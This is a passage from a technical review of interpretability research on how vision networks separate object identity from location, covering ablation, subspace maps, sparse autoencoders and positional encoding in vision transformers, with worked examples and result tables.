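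To address that objection, researchers can vary the tasks. A transistor that seemed specific to Donkey Kong would no longer seem so if removing it also stopped a fourth game. If set A is dedicated to identity, removing it should impair the naming of animals, vehicles and letters, whether or not their positions in the image vary, and should not affect any test of location, including pointing to a corner and comparing two positions. Passing many such tests makes it less likely that set A is some other component that only particular tasks need, but can't rule out one that all the identity tasks happen to share. To rule that out, researchers would need to work out what the units compute.

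### Selective units and their importance

It may seem easier to skip the ablation rankings and choose units by their responses, for example by silencing those that respond to one category and calling them identity units. Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption behind this in 2018. For each unit, they compared its average activation for the category that excited it most, μ_max, with its average for all the others, μ_rest:

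selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose activation averages 4 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.6. The researchers then silenced each unit and measured how much the network's error rose.

Selective units were not especially important. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relation, and later layers showed none. The results were similar for a measure of how much information each unit carried about all categories together. Meyes and colleagues saw the same thing in individual units. Silencing a unit that mattered mainly for recognising the digit 1 lowered their digit network's overall accuracy by 11.6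 points, while silencing one that mattered for several digits lowered it by 44.5 points.

Redundancy complicates this evidence too. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes follow-up work that confirmed the result for single units but, when researchers silenced many units together, found signs that selectivity helps. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can impair them. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data.

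All of this work concerns selectivity for categories, and units that respond to particular locations may behave differently. Still, it shows why the test for double dissociation should rank units by their effect on the network's answers, since a unit that responds strongly to an object's location may contribute little to reporting it.

Failing to find a double dissociation is also hard to interpret, because two tasks that share every unit may still depend on separate subspaces. Researchers can remove subspaces instead of units, and *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) does so with random subspaces of equal dimension as controls. Removing subspaces does not always reveal a separation. Saha and colleagues could dissociate content from style in vision models, but not content from category.

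## Separate directions in a shared population of units

To find separate subspaces in units that two functions share, researchers have to search for directions in activation space and then remove them. A flexible enough search might seem to succeed in any network, so the results need careful controls.

### Two mixed units

The pair of mixed units described earlier shows how removing a direction differs from silencing a unit. Let i stand for identity (1 for a dog, −1 for a cat) and l for location (1 for right, −1 for left). The activations are

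u₁ = i + l and u₂ = i − l

A readout recovers identity as (u₁ + u₂)/2 and location as (u₁ − u₂)/2. To remove a direction d from the activations u, one subtracts the part of u that lies along it:

u − (u · d / d · d) d

For d = (1, 1), u · d is 2i and d · d is 2, so the subtraction removes (i, i) and leaves (l, −l).

| Image | u₁, u₂ | Unit 1 silenced | Direction (1, 1) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
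| Dog on the right | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Dog on the left | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Cat on the right | 0, −2 | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Cat on the left | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Silencing unit 1 gives a dog on the right and a cat on the left the same activations, so the readout is at chance on both tasks for those two inputs. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on both tasks, and silencing unit 2 lowers it by the same amount. Removing the direction (1, 1) makes dogs and cats identical but leaves the location readout exactly right, and removing (1, −1) does the reverse. The network therefore shows a double dissociation when directions are ablated, even though it has no identity unit or location unit.

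### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Both units in this example have mixed selectivity, which is a property of single units. The network also has a distributed code, because each variable is spread over more than one unit. Neither property prevents removing one variable without the other.

Superposition can prevent variables from being read or removed independently. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has units, by giving them directions that are not at right angles. The two-unit network has two variables and two dimensions, so nothing is superposed. If it also had to represent pose, it could place the three directions 120° apart, but reading one variable along its own direction would then pick up minus half of each of the others. This arrangement works well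 only if the variables are rarely active together. Removing one direction would also remove a quarter of the signal along each of the other two.

Saha and colleagues define functional modularity by double dissociation, which is a test of how damage affects a network's functions. A distributed code can be modular, as in the two-unit network, but not all distributed codes are.

### Three kinds of map

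Saha and colleagues search for modules by applying a matrix Q to a layer's activations h and dividing the result into blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The block z_A should serve function A and z_B function B, while the residual z_res keeps everything else. The researchers compare three families of Q:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- An orthogonal map satisfies QᵀQ = I. It rotates the activation space and preserves all lengths and angles.
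- An invertible map may also stretch and shear the space, within a limit on its condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction.

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible. The most restricted of these three families of maps that separates two functions therefore indicates how the network arranges them.

A rotation is enough to separate the variables in the two units above, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. In a network with u₁ = 2i + l and u₂ = i + l, an invertible map separates the variables, since u₁ − u₂ = i and 2u₂ − u₁ = l. But no rotation isolates both, because the two combinations, (1, −1) and (−1, 2), are not at right angles.

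Training finds a suitable Q by gradient descent. A permutation is an all-or-nothing assignment, so the researchers train a table of fractional assignments and round it to the nearest permutation afterwards. What the training rewards depends on the type of network. For recurrent networks, which had explicit tasks, linear readouts f_A and f_B learn together with Q to minimise

error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + a term that keeps Q in its family

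Each block must carry enough information for its own task, but this sum does not penalise a block for also carrying information about the other task.

For vision models, training uses pairs of images that share one property and differ in the other. The loss for block A is the average over images x of

−log [exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x⁺))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x⁻))/τ)]

where x⁺ shares property A with x, the sum runs over other images x⁻, sim measures similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of it. The loss falls when images that share property A lie close together in block A. Block B has a corresponding loss.

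To score an ablation, Saha and colleagues use a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own block is removed, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the drop when the other block is removed. The index is strict because it subtracts the larger unintended loss from the smaller intended one. In the invented example of unit ablation, the network with a double dissociation lost 40 and 36 points on the intended tasks and 4 and 3 on the others, so it scores 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. The other network scores 0 because its smaller intended loss, 4 points, was less than its larger unintended loss, 32 points.

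### Results in recurrent networks

The 11-task recurrent networks described earlier had 256 units. The two tasks that Saha and colleagues tried to separate share no computation. The researchers compared two activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its activation. Softplus never gives negative values, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1.

| Map | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
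| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The ranking in the top row compares how much each unit's activation varies during each task. By this measure, 74% of units in the softplus network specialised in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Training a permutation to find a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A researcher who looked only at units would have concluded that the tanh network had no modules for these tasks.

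A further experiment is closer to the case of identity and location, because both variables are present on every trial. Networks received noisy evidence about a stimulus's motion and colour, and a cue told them which one to report. Permutations and rotations scored near zero. Invertible maps produced a clear double dissociation, averaged here over ten networks:

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
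|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. That is high for this task, because guessing is right half the time and a network reduced to guessing would lose only 37 points. Removing the residual, which lies outside the two selective subspaces, harmed both tasks about equally. Saha and colleagues take this to mean that the residual holds shared or redundant information.

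A direction that predicts a feature may not be one the network uses. In the same networks, regression found one direction that predicted motion well (R² = 0.77) and another, almost at right angles to it, that predicted colour (R² = 0.76), but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The index kept rising until each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions, so a single probe direction would have been a misleading guide to what the network depended on.

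The comparison with vision is limited because these networks received motion and colour as separate input numbers, whereas a vision network has to extract identity and location from the same pixels.

### Style and content in vision models

For the vision models, Saha and colleagues repainted each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. Images made from the same photograph share content, and images made from the same painting share style. The test set combined each of 100 new photographs with each of 100 new styles, so every test image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

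The researchers then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio R_s is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio R_c is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Map | Swin-Base, style / content | ConvNeXt-Base, style / content | ResNet-50, style / content |
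|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 1.7 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 / 2.6 | 7.4 / 3.4 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Invertible | 16.1 / 5.3 | 15.3 / 10.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

Swin-Base is a transformer that restricts attention to windows of the image, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with some design elements taken from transformers. In Swin-Base, regrouping units barely separated object identity from location, rotation separated them moderately, and an invertible map separated them well.

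The separation was incomplete. With the invertible map, a good deal of content information remained in Swin-Base's style subspace, where the nearest neighbour had the right content 69% as often as in the content subspace. Very little style information remained in the content subspace, where the corresponding figure for style was 14%.

ResNets were the main exception. Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks encode style in a form that linear maps can't easily separate. ConvNeXt and the older VGG networks did separate style from content, so convolution itself is not the obstacle. But much of the evidence on location in convolutional networks comes from ResNets, which may not arrange information as a Swin transformer does.

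Brain scans that were not used in training provided a further check. The style subspaces better predicted responses in the early visual areas V1 and V2, while the content subspaces better predicted responses in higher areas associated with object recognition. This supports the idea that the subspaces carry different information, but the contrast is between early and higher visual areas, not between the ventral and dorsal streams.

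The results have two main limits for identity and location. First, the image pairs build in the broad meaning of "content" noted earlier. A repainted photograph keeps the same dog in the same place, and a different photograph usually changes both, so the training did not require Q to separate identity from layout. Second, the vision results rest on retrieval. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces and measured behaviour only in the recurrent networks, and they call the equivalent test in vision models a natural next step. Good retrieval can't replace that test, because removing readable directions had almost no effect in the motion and colour networks.

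### Whether a flexible map finds separation anywhere

The objection to this method is that a flexible enough map may create the separation it reports. Suppose linear probes can read identity as w₁ · h and location as w₂ · h. Unless w₁ and w₂ are parallel, there is an invertible matrix Q with w₁ as one row and w₂ as another. Q puts identity and location in different coordinates, however the network uses them. In this sense, any two variables that linear probes can read would count as separate unless they are proportional to each other.

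Saha and colleagues answer with several controls:

- For pairs of tasks that share a core computation, even the best invertible map scored at most 0.052, compared with 0.704 and 0.472 for the unrelated pair in softplus and tanh networks.
- In the motion and colour networks, learned maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010.
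- With shuffled style and content labels, the retrieval ratios in Swin-Base stayed close to 1.
- On handwritten digits in 100 styles, the method separated content from style but not content from digit category.

These results show that flexibility alone does not produce a double dissociation. The maps fitted to shuffled answers are a more convincing control than the random maps because they went through the same optimisation, whereas a random subspace is unlikely to match anything the network uses. For the recurrent networks, the ablations are good evidence against the objection, because rearranging coordinates doesn't guarantee that removing one block will damage one ability and spare the other.

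The answer is weaker for vision. Shuffled labels contain nothing to separate, and digit category can't be separated from exact content because the content determines the category. Identity and location might be distinct, readable variables that a network uses together, and neither control tests that case. Some of the invertible maps also had condition numbers around 10,000, so they could magnify differences that are tiny in the original activations. Saha and colleagues found separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme stretching is unlikely to explain the result. But only an ablation can show whether the rest of a vision model depends on the differences the map magnifies.

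The rise from 0.37 to 0.47 in the tanh network is weaker evidence for oblique axes than the motion and colour result, where rotations failed and invertible maps succeeded. For the 11-task networks, the search for an invertible map started from the trained orthogonal one, and the researchers kept whichever version did best on an approximate selectivity score. This biases the comparison towards the invertible map, which is more flexible.

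### A test for identity and location

The same method could test identity against location with different images. Each image would be paired with one of the same object elsewhere and one of a different object in the same place. Rendered scenes like those of Xie and colleagues would supply exact labels. Background, pose and distance should vary within both kinds of pair, or the location subspace might capture the background instead. The test images should contain new objects for the location pairs and new places for the identity pairs.

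The network should output both the category and the coordinates, so that the test measures the network's own outputs rather than those of a new probe. Object detectors do this, and DETR computes both outputs from a single vector for each object. Removing directions from that vector's final state would reveal little beyond the weights that produce the two outputs, so removing them at an earlier decoder layer would be more informative.

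The choice of layer raises another problem. Averaging over the grid, as Saha and colleagues did in their vision models, discards much of the location information. If the layer keeps its grid, location may depend on which cell contains the object's features, and removing the same subspace from every cell would not erase that information. A vector that describes one object avoids this problem.

After training the map, researchers would remove each subspace in turn, run the remaining layers, and measure both outputs. As controls, they would use random subspaces of equal size and maps trained on shuffled labels. If the index were high only for invertible maps, that would mean the subspaces were separate but not orthogonal. If removing either subspace made both outputs less accurate, that would suggest shared features, though the same could happen if the search failed to find separate subspaces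 that exist.

### What sparse autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders search for many individual features instead of two large subspaces. Such an autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector e as

e ≈ b + Σ zₖ dₖ

where each dₖ is a learned direction and only a few of the coefficients zₖ are active at once. There are usually more directions than units, because researchers developed the method to recover features in superposition.

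Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained sparse autoencoders on four vision transformers that add position embeddings at the input. In a model trained on labelled images, about 20 of 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns of the grid, mostly in bands one or two patches wide. Setting these features to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing the same number of random features left it at 99.1%. Removing only the row features reduced the row probe's R² to 0.51, while the column probe's stayed at 0.92 or above. Removing the column features instead lowered the column probe's R² and had little effect on the row probe's.

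These features represent token position, not object location, but they matter for identifying objects. Swapping them between patches without changing the image reduced classification accuracy by 24 to 31 points across the four models. Identifying an object evidently depends on how its parts are arranged, which a classifier can't determine if the patches carry the wrong positions.

A network can also record an object's location without a location feature. If a "cat" feature is active on the tokens that cover the cat, the feature identifies the object and the positions of those tokens show where it is. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this holds fairly well in DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. In CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, a "cat" feature could be active on a token whose patch contained no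 cat.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how consistently CLIP's features activate on the same visual content when the crop shifts. They cropped each image twice, one patch apart, and compared each feature's activations on the patches that both crops contained. Activations of "local" features stayed on the same content, while those of "global" features moved elsewhere. The researchers then removed each group of features from the final layer's patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left.

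| CLIP model | Features removed | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 74.82% | 25.87 |
| B/16 | Global | 75.54% | 26.02 |
| B/16 | Local | 64.86% | 11.65 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | None | 80.69% | 24.89 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Global | 82.11% | 24.00 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Local | 82.89% | 15.48 |

Removing local features always hurt segmentation and also hurt depth estimation. It hurt classification in the smaller model, but in the high-resolution L/14 model classification improved while the segmentation score fell by more than a third. This is a single dissociation, because removing global features did not impair classification in any model. Because the probes were new, the experiment shows what information remained readable, but not whether CLIP uses it.

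Neither study shows whether individual features mix place and content. A feature that responded only to dogs on the left could pass as a column feature in Mannes and colleagues' screening. It could also count as local for Ro and colleagues, because a shift of one patch would hardly affect it. To detect such a feature, researchers would have to move the same object across the image and put different objects in the same place. Statistical methods can separate position from content without finding individual features, as *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) does for token position.

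### Doubts about the features

A sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately without finding features that people can understand. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models and three sets of images. Nearly all reproduced at least 90% of the variance in the activations. To measure interpretability, the researchers used one model to caption parts of each image and a language model to generate an explanation, from the captions, of what made a feature active. The language model then predicted the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations did not exceed 0.44 for any autoencoder, and this score did not agree with the standard measures of interpretability.

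In a study with 16 people, the score correlated with human judgements at 0.62, but this result rests on 14 images and two features, and its confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The instructions for the captions also asked only for textures, shapes and colours, so a consistent feature for the left edge of the image might still score badly. Low scores are a reason to distrust the labels people give to features, but they are weak evidence that a network lacks features for location.

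Reconstruction errors can also affect conclusions about position. When Mannes and colleagues added back the part of the activations that their autoencoders had failed to reproduce, the position probe recovered to between 57% and 93% with the position features still set to zero. In transformers that encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, reconstruction alone changed the measured spatial structure so much that the researchers turned to other methods.

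*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation, which avoids the reconstruction errors that come from approximating it. The method collects the image regions that excite the unit most, groups them by which units in the previous layer contributed, and then divides the unit's incoming weights among the subunits. In DINOv2, this separated unrelated concepts that had excited the same unit.

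Splitting a unit in this way suits concepts that appear in different images, but every object has both an identity and a location. The unit u₁ = i + l is most active for a dog on the right, so its strongest examples all share the same identity and location, and grouping them would give no reason to divide the unit. Separating variables like these calls for images that change one while holding the other fixed.

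## Position and content in the attention of vision transformers

A network may not process identity and location in separate steps, even if they lie along separate directions in a layer. In a vision transformer, attention is the natural place to look for such steps because only attention moves information between patches. Most of the research concerns the position of tokens, so it applies only indirectly to the location of objects.

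### How position enters a transformer

An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. When token *i* gathers information, its score for token *j* is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and token *i* receives the weighted sum of the values:

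a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₘ exp(s_im)

output_i = Σⱼ a_ij v_j

Queries and keys thus decide which patches exchange information, and values determine what they pass on.

These formulas don't depend on the order of the tokens, so if someone shuffled the patches of a photograph, each patch would receive the same output as before. A transformer needs a positional encoding to tell one arrangement from another. The learned embeddings described earlier make position part of the token at the input, and later layers can keep it, change it or lose it. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, compare these embeddings with two encodings that act inside attention.

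Rotary encoding leaves the tokens alone and rotates their queries and keys. It takes the numbers in each vector in pairs, treats a pair as a point in a plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's place. Suppose a query and a key both start as (1, 0) and turn by an angle θ per place. They become (cos iθ, sin iθ) and (cos jθ, sin jθ), and their dot product is

cos((i − j)θ)

The score depends on how far apart the tokens are, but not on where they are. Different pairs of numbers turn at different rates, so some respond to small shifts and others only to large ones.

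A linear distance bias, known as ALiBi, is simpler. It subtracts a penalty from each score:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d − m · distance(i, j)

The constant m can differ between heads. With m = 1, the penalty reduces the weight on a patch three places away, relative to a patch's weight on itself, to about a twentieth of what it would otherwise be (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A head with a small m can gather information from farther away.

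### Splitting activations into position and content

With learned embeddings, position and content mix in every token from the start. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* separates them statistically. It writes the activation of the token at position p, for image x, as

f_p(x) = μ + π_p + c_p(x)

Here μ is the layer's average over all images and positions. The position effect π_p is the average at position p minus μ, and the content residual c_p(x) is the remainder.

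In a simple example with two images and two positions, each activation is a single number. The overall mean of the four activations is (1 + 3 + 3 + 9)/4 = 4.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, image A | 1 | 3 |
| Activation, image B | 3 | 9 |
| Average over images | 2 | 6 |
| Position effect | −2 | +2 |
| Residual, image A | −1 | −3 |
| Residual, image B | 1 | 3 |

The researchers applied this split to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in two transformers of the same size. ViT-B/16 was trained on labelled images and divides each image into 196 patches. DINOv2-B/14 was trained without labels and uses 256 patches per image.

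To check the split, the researchers trained linear probes to predict each patch's exact position on the grid. With the full activations, accuracy was nearly perfect in the early layers of both networks. DINOv2's accuracy was much higher than the other network's in layers 5 to 8, and both ended at about 20%, still far above chance (about 0.5% for 196 positions and 0.4% for 256). With the content residuals alone, accuracy was at chance in every layer. The researchers conclude that the split removes position cleanly.

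But that second result partly follows from the construction. In the example, the residuals average zero at position 1 and zero at position 2. Suppose a probe ŷ = wr + b tries to predict −1 for position 1 and +1 for position 2 from the residual r. Its total squared error over the four tokens is

4 + 20w² + 4b²

which is smallest when w and b are both zero. The best probe ignores the residual and gives both positions the same score. Cross-entropy, which the researchers used, leads to the same place. If all the weights start at zero, the correction for each position depends only on sums of residuals that are themselves zero. (A hand-picked cut-off at 2 would place three of the four tokens correctly, but training has no reason to settle on it.) The researchers also scored their probes on the tokens used to train them, so new images had no chance to upset the result.

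Position can still be determined perfectly from the residuals in the example. Their size is always 1 at position 1 and always 3 at position 2, so a probe given r² would never make a mistake. In a real network, residuals could vary more in the middle of the grid than at the edges, for instance because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. A linear probe on the residuals can't detect this difference, but the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could use it.

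The split counts an object's location as "content", because it varies from image to image, and this matters more for the question of "what" and "where". "Position" covers only what is the same for a patch in every image. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on the patch that contains a dog and 0 elsewhere. The dog is at position 1 in image A and position 2 in image B, so the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean is ½ and both position effects are zero. The residuals are (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and they contain all of the network's information about where the dog is.

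### What queries and keys compare

The second half of the method examines the comparison between queries and keys. Leaving normalisation aside, a head's score for two tokens is x_iᵀ W x_j, where W combines the weights that produce the queries and keys. (It is the matrix M in the earlier formula with four terms.) A singular value decomposition rewrites W so that the score becomes a sum of separate products:

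x_iᵀ W x_j = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · x_i)(vₖ · x_j)

Each term, called a mode, is the product of the query token's component along direction uₖ, the key token's component along direction vₖ, and the strength σₖ. The u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the v directions, so a query component along u₁ has no effect on how the head uses v₂. Each head in these networks has 64 modes.

Each token is the sum of a mean, a position part and a content part, so each mode contains nine products, or six if we ignore which side is the query. The researchers call the squared size of a product its energy. In DINOv2, some content–content modes connect an eye to a head or an ear to a snout. Some position–position modes follow left-to-right or top-to-bottom gradients regardless of what the image shows. In content–position modes, one side responds to what a patch contains and the other to a place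 on the grid.

Content–content products had the most energy in both networks, followed by content–position products. Together, the two dominated most clearly in the deeper layers. In every layer, DINOv2 gave more energy to content–position products than the supervised network did. It also spread its energy over many modes, while the supervised network concentrated it in a few. The researchers conclude that attention reflects the meaning of patches more than their positions.

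However, a term can have most of the energy in a token's attention scores without affecting its attention weights, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all of the scores. As an invented example, suppose that content adds 10 to a token's scores for each of two patches, while position adds 0 to the first and 2 to the second. Content then has 200/204, or 98%, of the energy, but the attention weights are 0.12 and 0.88, exactly as they would be if the content term were zero. Something like this could happen in late layers, where *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* found that the tokens of an image hold roughly the same information.

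The products that involve the key's mean add the same amount to a token's score for every patch, so they can't affect its attention weights, however much energy they have.

Measuring the influence of position would require removing the position component from the queries and keys and checking how the network's output changes. The closest evidence is that classification accuracy fell when Mannes and colleagues swapped position features between patches. They intervened on whole tokens rather than on attention scores, but their result shows that a network can depend heavily on position even if content has most of the energy.

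### Specialised heads and modes

Whether individual heads specialise matters for method as well as theory. If each head performed a little of every operation, analysing heads one at a time would reveal only fragments of what the network does. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* tests whether heads specialise. For each of a network's 9,216 modes, the researchers compared its contributions to products involving the mean, position and content, and plotted the mode in a triangle with one corner for each. Most modes lay near a corner instead of in the middle, and they clustered slightly more tightly at the corners in DINOv2.

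The researchers report the same differentiation among whole heads. Some work mainly with content, some mainly with position, and some with both. They argue that analyzing heads one at a time is therefore not fundamentally incomplete. Because the pattern appeared in both networks, they suggest that it comes from having several heads rather than from a particular kind of training. Two networks are limited evidence for this, but the comparison is relevant because only one was trained with labels.

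This is a reasonable defence of studying single heads, but the evidence is stronger for modes. The triangles plot modes, and in the paper's appendix the finest specialisation also appears in modes, with different modes of one head serving different kinds of interaction. If so, silencing a whole head would remove several operations at once.

The way the researchers calculated the plots may also exaggerate specialisation. According to the appendix, they scaled each kind of product separately, so that its energies add up to one across a head's modes. A mode with 10% of its head's position energy and 1% of its content energy would therefore appear close to the position corner of the triangle, even if the head had a thousand times more content energy than position energy. In that case, the mode itself would have a hundred times more content energy than position energy. A mode's place in the triangle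 shows which kind of energy it has more of relative to the head's other modes, which may not be the kind it has most of.

### The shape of the position code

The position effects π_p are vectors, one for each cell of the grid. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which they vary most. Plotted along the first three, DINOv2's position vectors formed a nearly flat sheet in all 12 layers, with neighbouring cells next to each other. In the supervised network, the sheet had shrunk to nearly a curve by layer 5, and neighbouring cells were no longer necessarily next to each other.

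The content residuals also differed. In DINOv2 they changed steadily from layer to layer, though the full activations partly hid this because their position component stayed the same. In the supervised network they changed much less. The researchers believe DINOv2 can recognise shapes as wholes because it keeps the grid while reworking the content. Their example is placing an eye in the context of a face rather than only sharpening the representation of the eye. This account is plausible, but they didn't test whether flattening DINOv2's grid makes it handle shape worse.

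*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already examined position in DINOv2 with a different method. They trained a linear decoder for patch position at each layer and examined its weight vectors, one per patch position. In early layers the decoder was nearly perfect, and these vectors pointed in many independent directions. Its accuracy fell sharply after layer 8, and by the final layers the vectors lay in a plane.

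Fel and colleagues compare the change to two kinds of code in the brain. Place cells each respond to one location, whereas an axis code has one dimension for horizontal position and another for vertical. At the depths where the plane appears, the decoder no longer identifies exact cells well, so its weights imperfectly reflect what the network represents. But the averages in the later study, which don't require a decoder, also show a two-dimensional sheet at those depths.

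The same group trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2. Nearly all the features were active only occasionally, but three were active throughout the dataset and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. DINOv2 thus has a small, permanent set of position features alongside a large set of content features.

In DINOv2, PCA maps of a single image usually follow the outlines of objects and change smoothly from patch to patch. Position doesn't account for this grouping. Fel and colleagues found that the maps stayed smooth after they removed position, and that the directions for position matched only about the third to fifth components.

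They also found that the patches where a feature is active don't always show where the object is. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The feature wasn't simply a background detector, because it disappeared when the researchers masked out the animal.

### Position that remains in the output

The final accuracy of about 20% suggests that both networks lose most of their position information. Pawlowsky and colleagues reached a different result for DINOv2 by predicting coordinates instead of exact cells. They fitted a linear probe to about 2.5% of the patches in an image and tested it on the rest. They used 100 electron microscope pictures of materials, which have no top, bottom or central object, 100 photographs of textures, and 100 images of pure noise. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means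 no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Model | Training | Encoding | R², microscope images | R², noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Base | No labels | Learned | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3, Small+ | No labels | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MAE, Base | No labels | Learned | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Segmentation | Learned | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ViT, Base | Labels | Learned | 0.07 | −0.05 |
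| CLIP, Base | Captions | Learned | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02, Base | Supervised | Rotary | 0.09 | −0.10 |

MAE learns by filling in hidden patches, and SAM outlines objects. Noise contains no object to locate, so the high values for noise are the clearest evidence that these probes decode token position.

DINOv2's accuracy and R² scores are compatible because the model loses the exact cell but keeps the approximate position. On a grid 16 cells wide, a probe that always missed by exactly one cell along each axis would have an accuracy of 0% but an R² of about 0.95, because the squared error in each coordinate would be 1 and the variance is 21.25. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that DINOv2's R² stays fairly constant across layers even as its individual channels become less positional.

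The results for the supervised network are harder to reconcile, with 20% accuracy in one study and an R² near zero in the other. The size of the probes' training sets may explain much of the difference. An image 700 pixels wide gives about 50 patches of 14 pixels along each side, or 2,500 in total, so 2.5% of them is only about 60 patches, each with 768 numbers. A probe trained on so few examples can detect position only where its signal is strong relative to everything else. The earlier probe had nearly a million tokens and could pick up a weak but consistent signal. The studies also used different images, so the comparison is loose.

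The table separates the effect of training from that of the encoding, since DINOv3 and EVA02 both use rotary encoding but score at opposite ends of the range. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that training without labels preserves position, though they can't yet explain why. SAM's high score could come from either stage of its training, because it began as an MAE network and then learned to outline objects under supervision. Position may simply be more useful to networks that must give an answer for every patch than to those that give one answer per image.

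DINOv3's top score is surprising because rotary encoding gives attention only relative positions. In a test of the encodings, a single attention layer had to turn a fixed grid of random numbers into coordinates. It succeeded with learned embeddings and with rotary encoding, but failed with ALiBi and with no encoding. Rotary encoding can thus support a map of absolute position. DINOv3 applies it in every layer, which fits the finding that the model's channels become more positional with depth.

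Position information in DINOv2 is spread across many channels, so studying single channels would miss most of it. A few channels are almost pure position gradients, whatever the image. But setting the four most positional ones to zero in the Small version only lowered the R² for predicting position from 0.86 to 0.84, because the rest of the layer carries the same information. In *ElasticDino*, Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) likewise report that distortions in flat areas of an image, which they attribute partly to positional encoding, affect many channels together. Position was still readable after they corrected these distortions.

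Pawlowsky and colleagues then tried to remove position entirely. They replaced DINOv2's learned positional embeddings with ALiBi and trained the network to reproduce its original outputs. Distances wrapped around the edges of the image, so no patch had a special position. The R² on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, but the features worked about as well as before for labelling the patches of ordinary photographs by category. A version with no positional encoding also did very well.

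Readable grid position and category information can therefore be separated, at least after retraining. This is consistent with the damage that Mannes and colleagues caused by swapping position features, because their networks had learned to rely on position and then received the wrong one, while this network had a chance to adapt. Position also seems to help in assembling large objects, which is part of identifying them. When the researchers enlarged a photograph, the original DINOv2 still gave the parts of a dog's head similar features, but the features in the ALiBi version drifted towards local colour and texture, and those in the network without any position encoding drifted further.

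### Layout in queries and keys, category in values

Attention uses queries and keys differently from values, so a network might encode layout in the queries and keys and category in the values. Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2023), in *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways*, looked for this division in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion combines convolutions with attention layers, so it isn't a standard vision transformer.

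They used spectral clustering, which starts from a graph that links patches according to their similarity. If A_ij is the strength of the link between patches *i* and *j*, the method gives each patch a short list of numbers X_i that keeps

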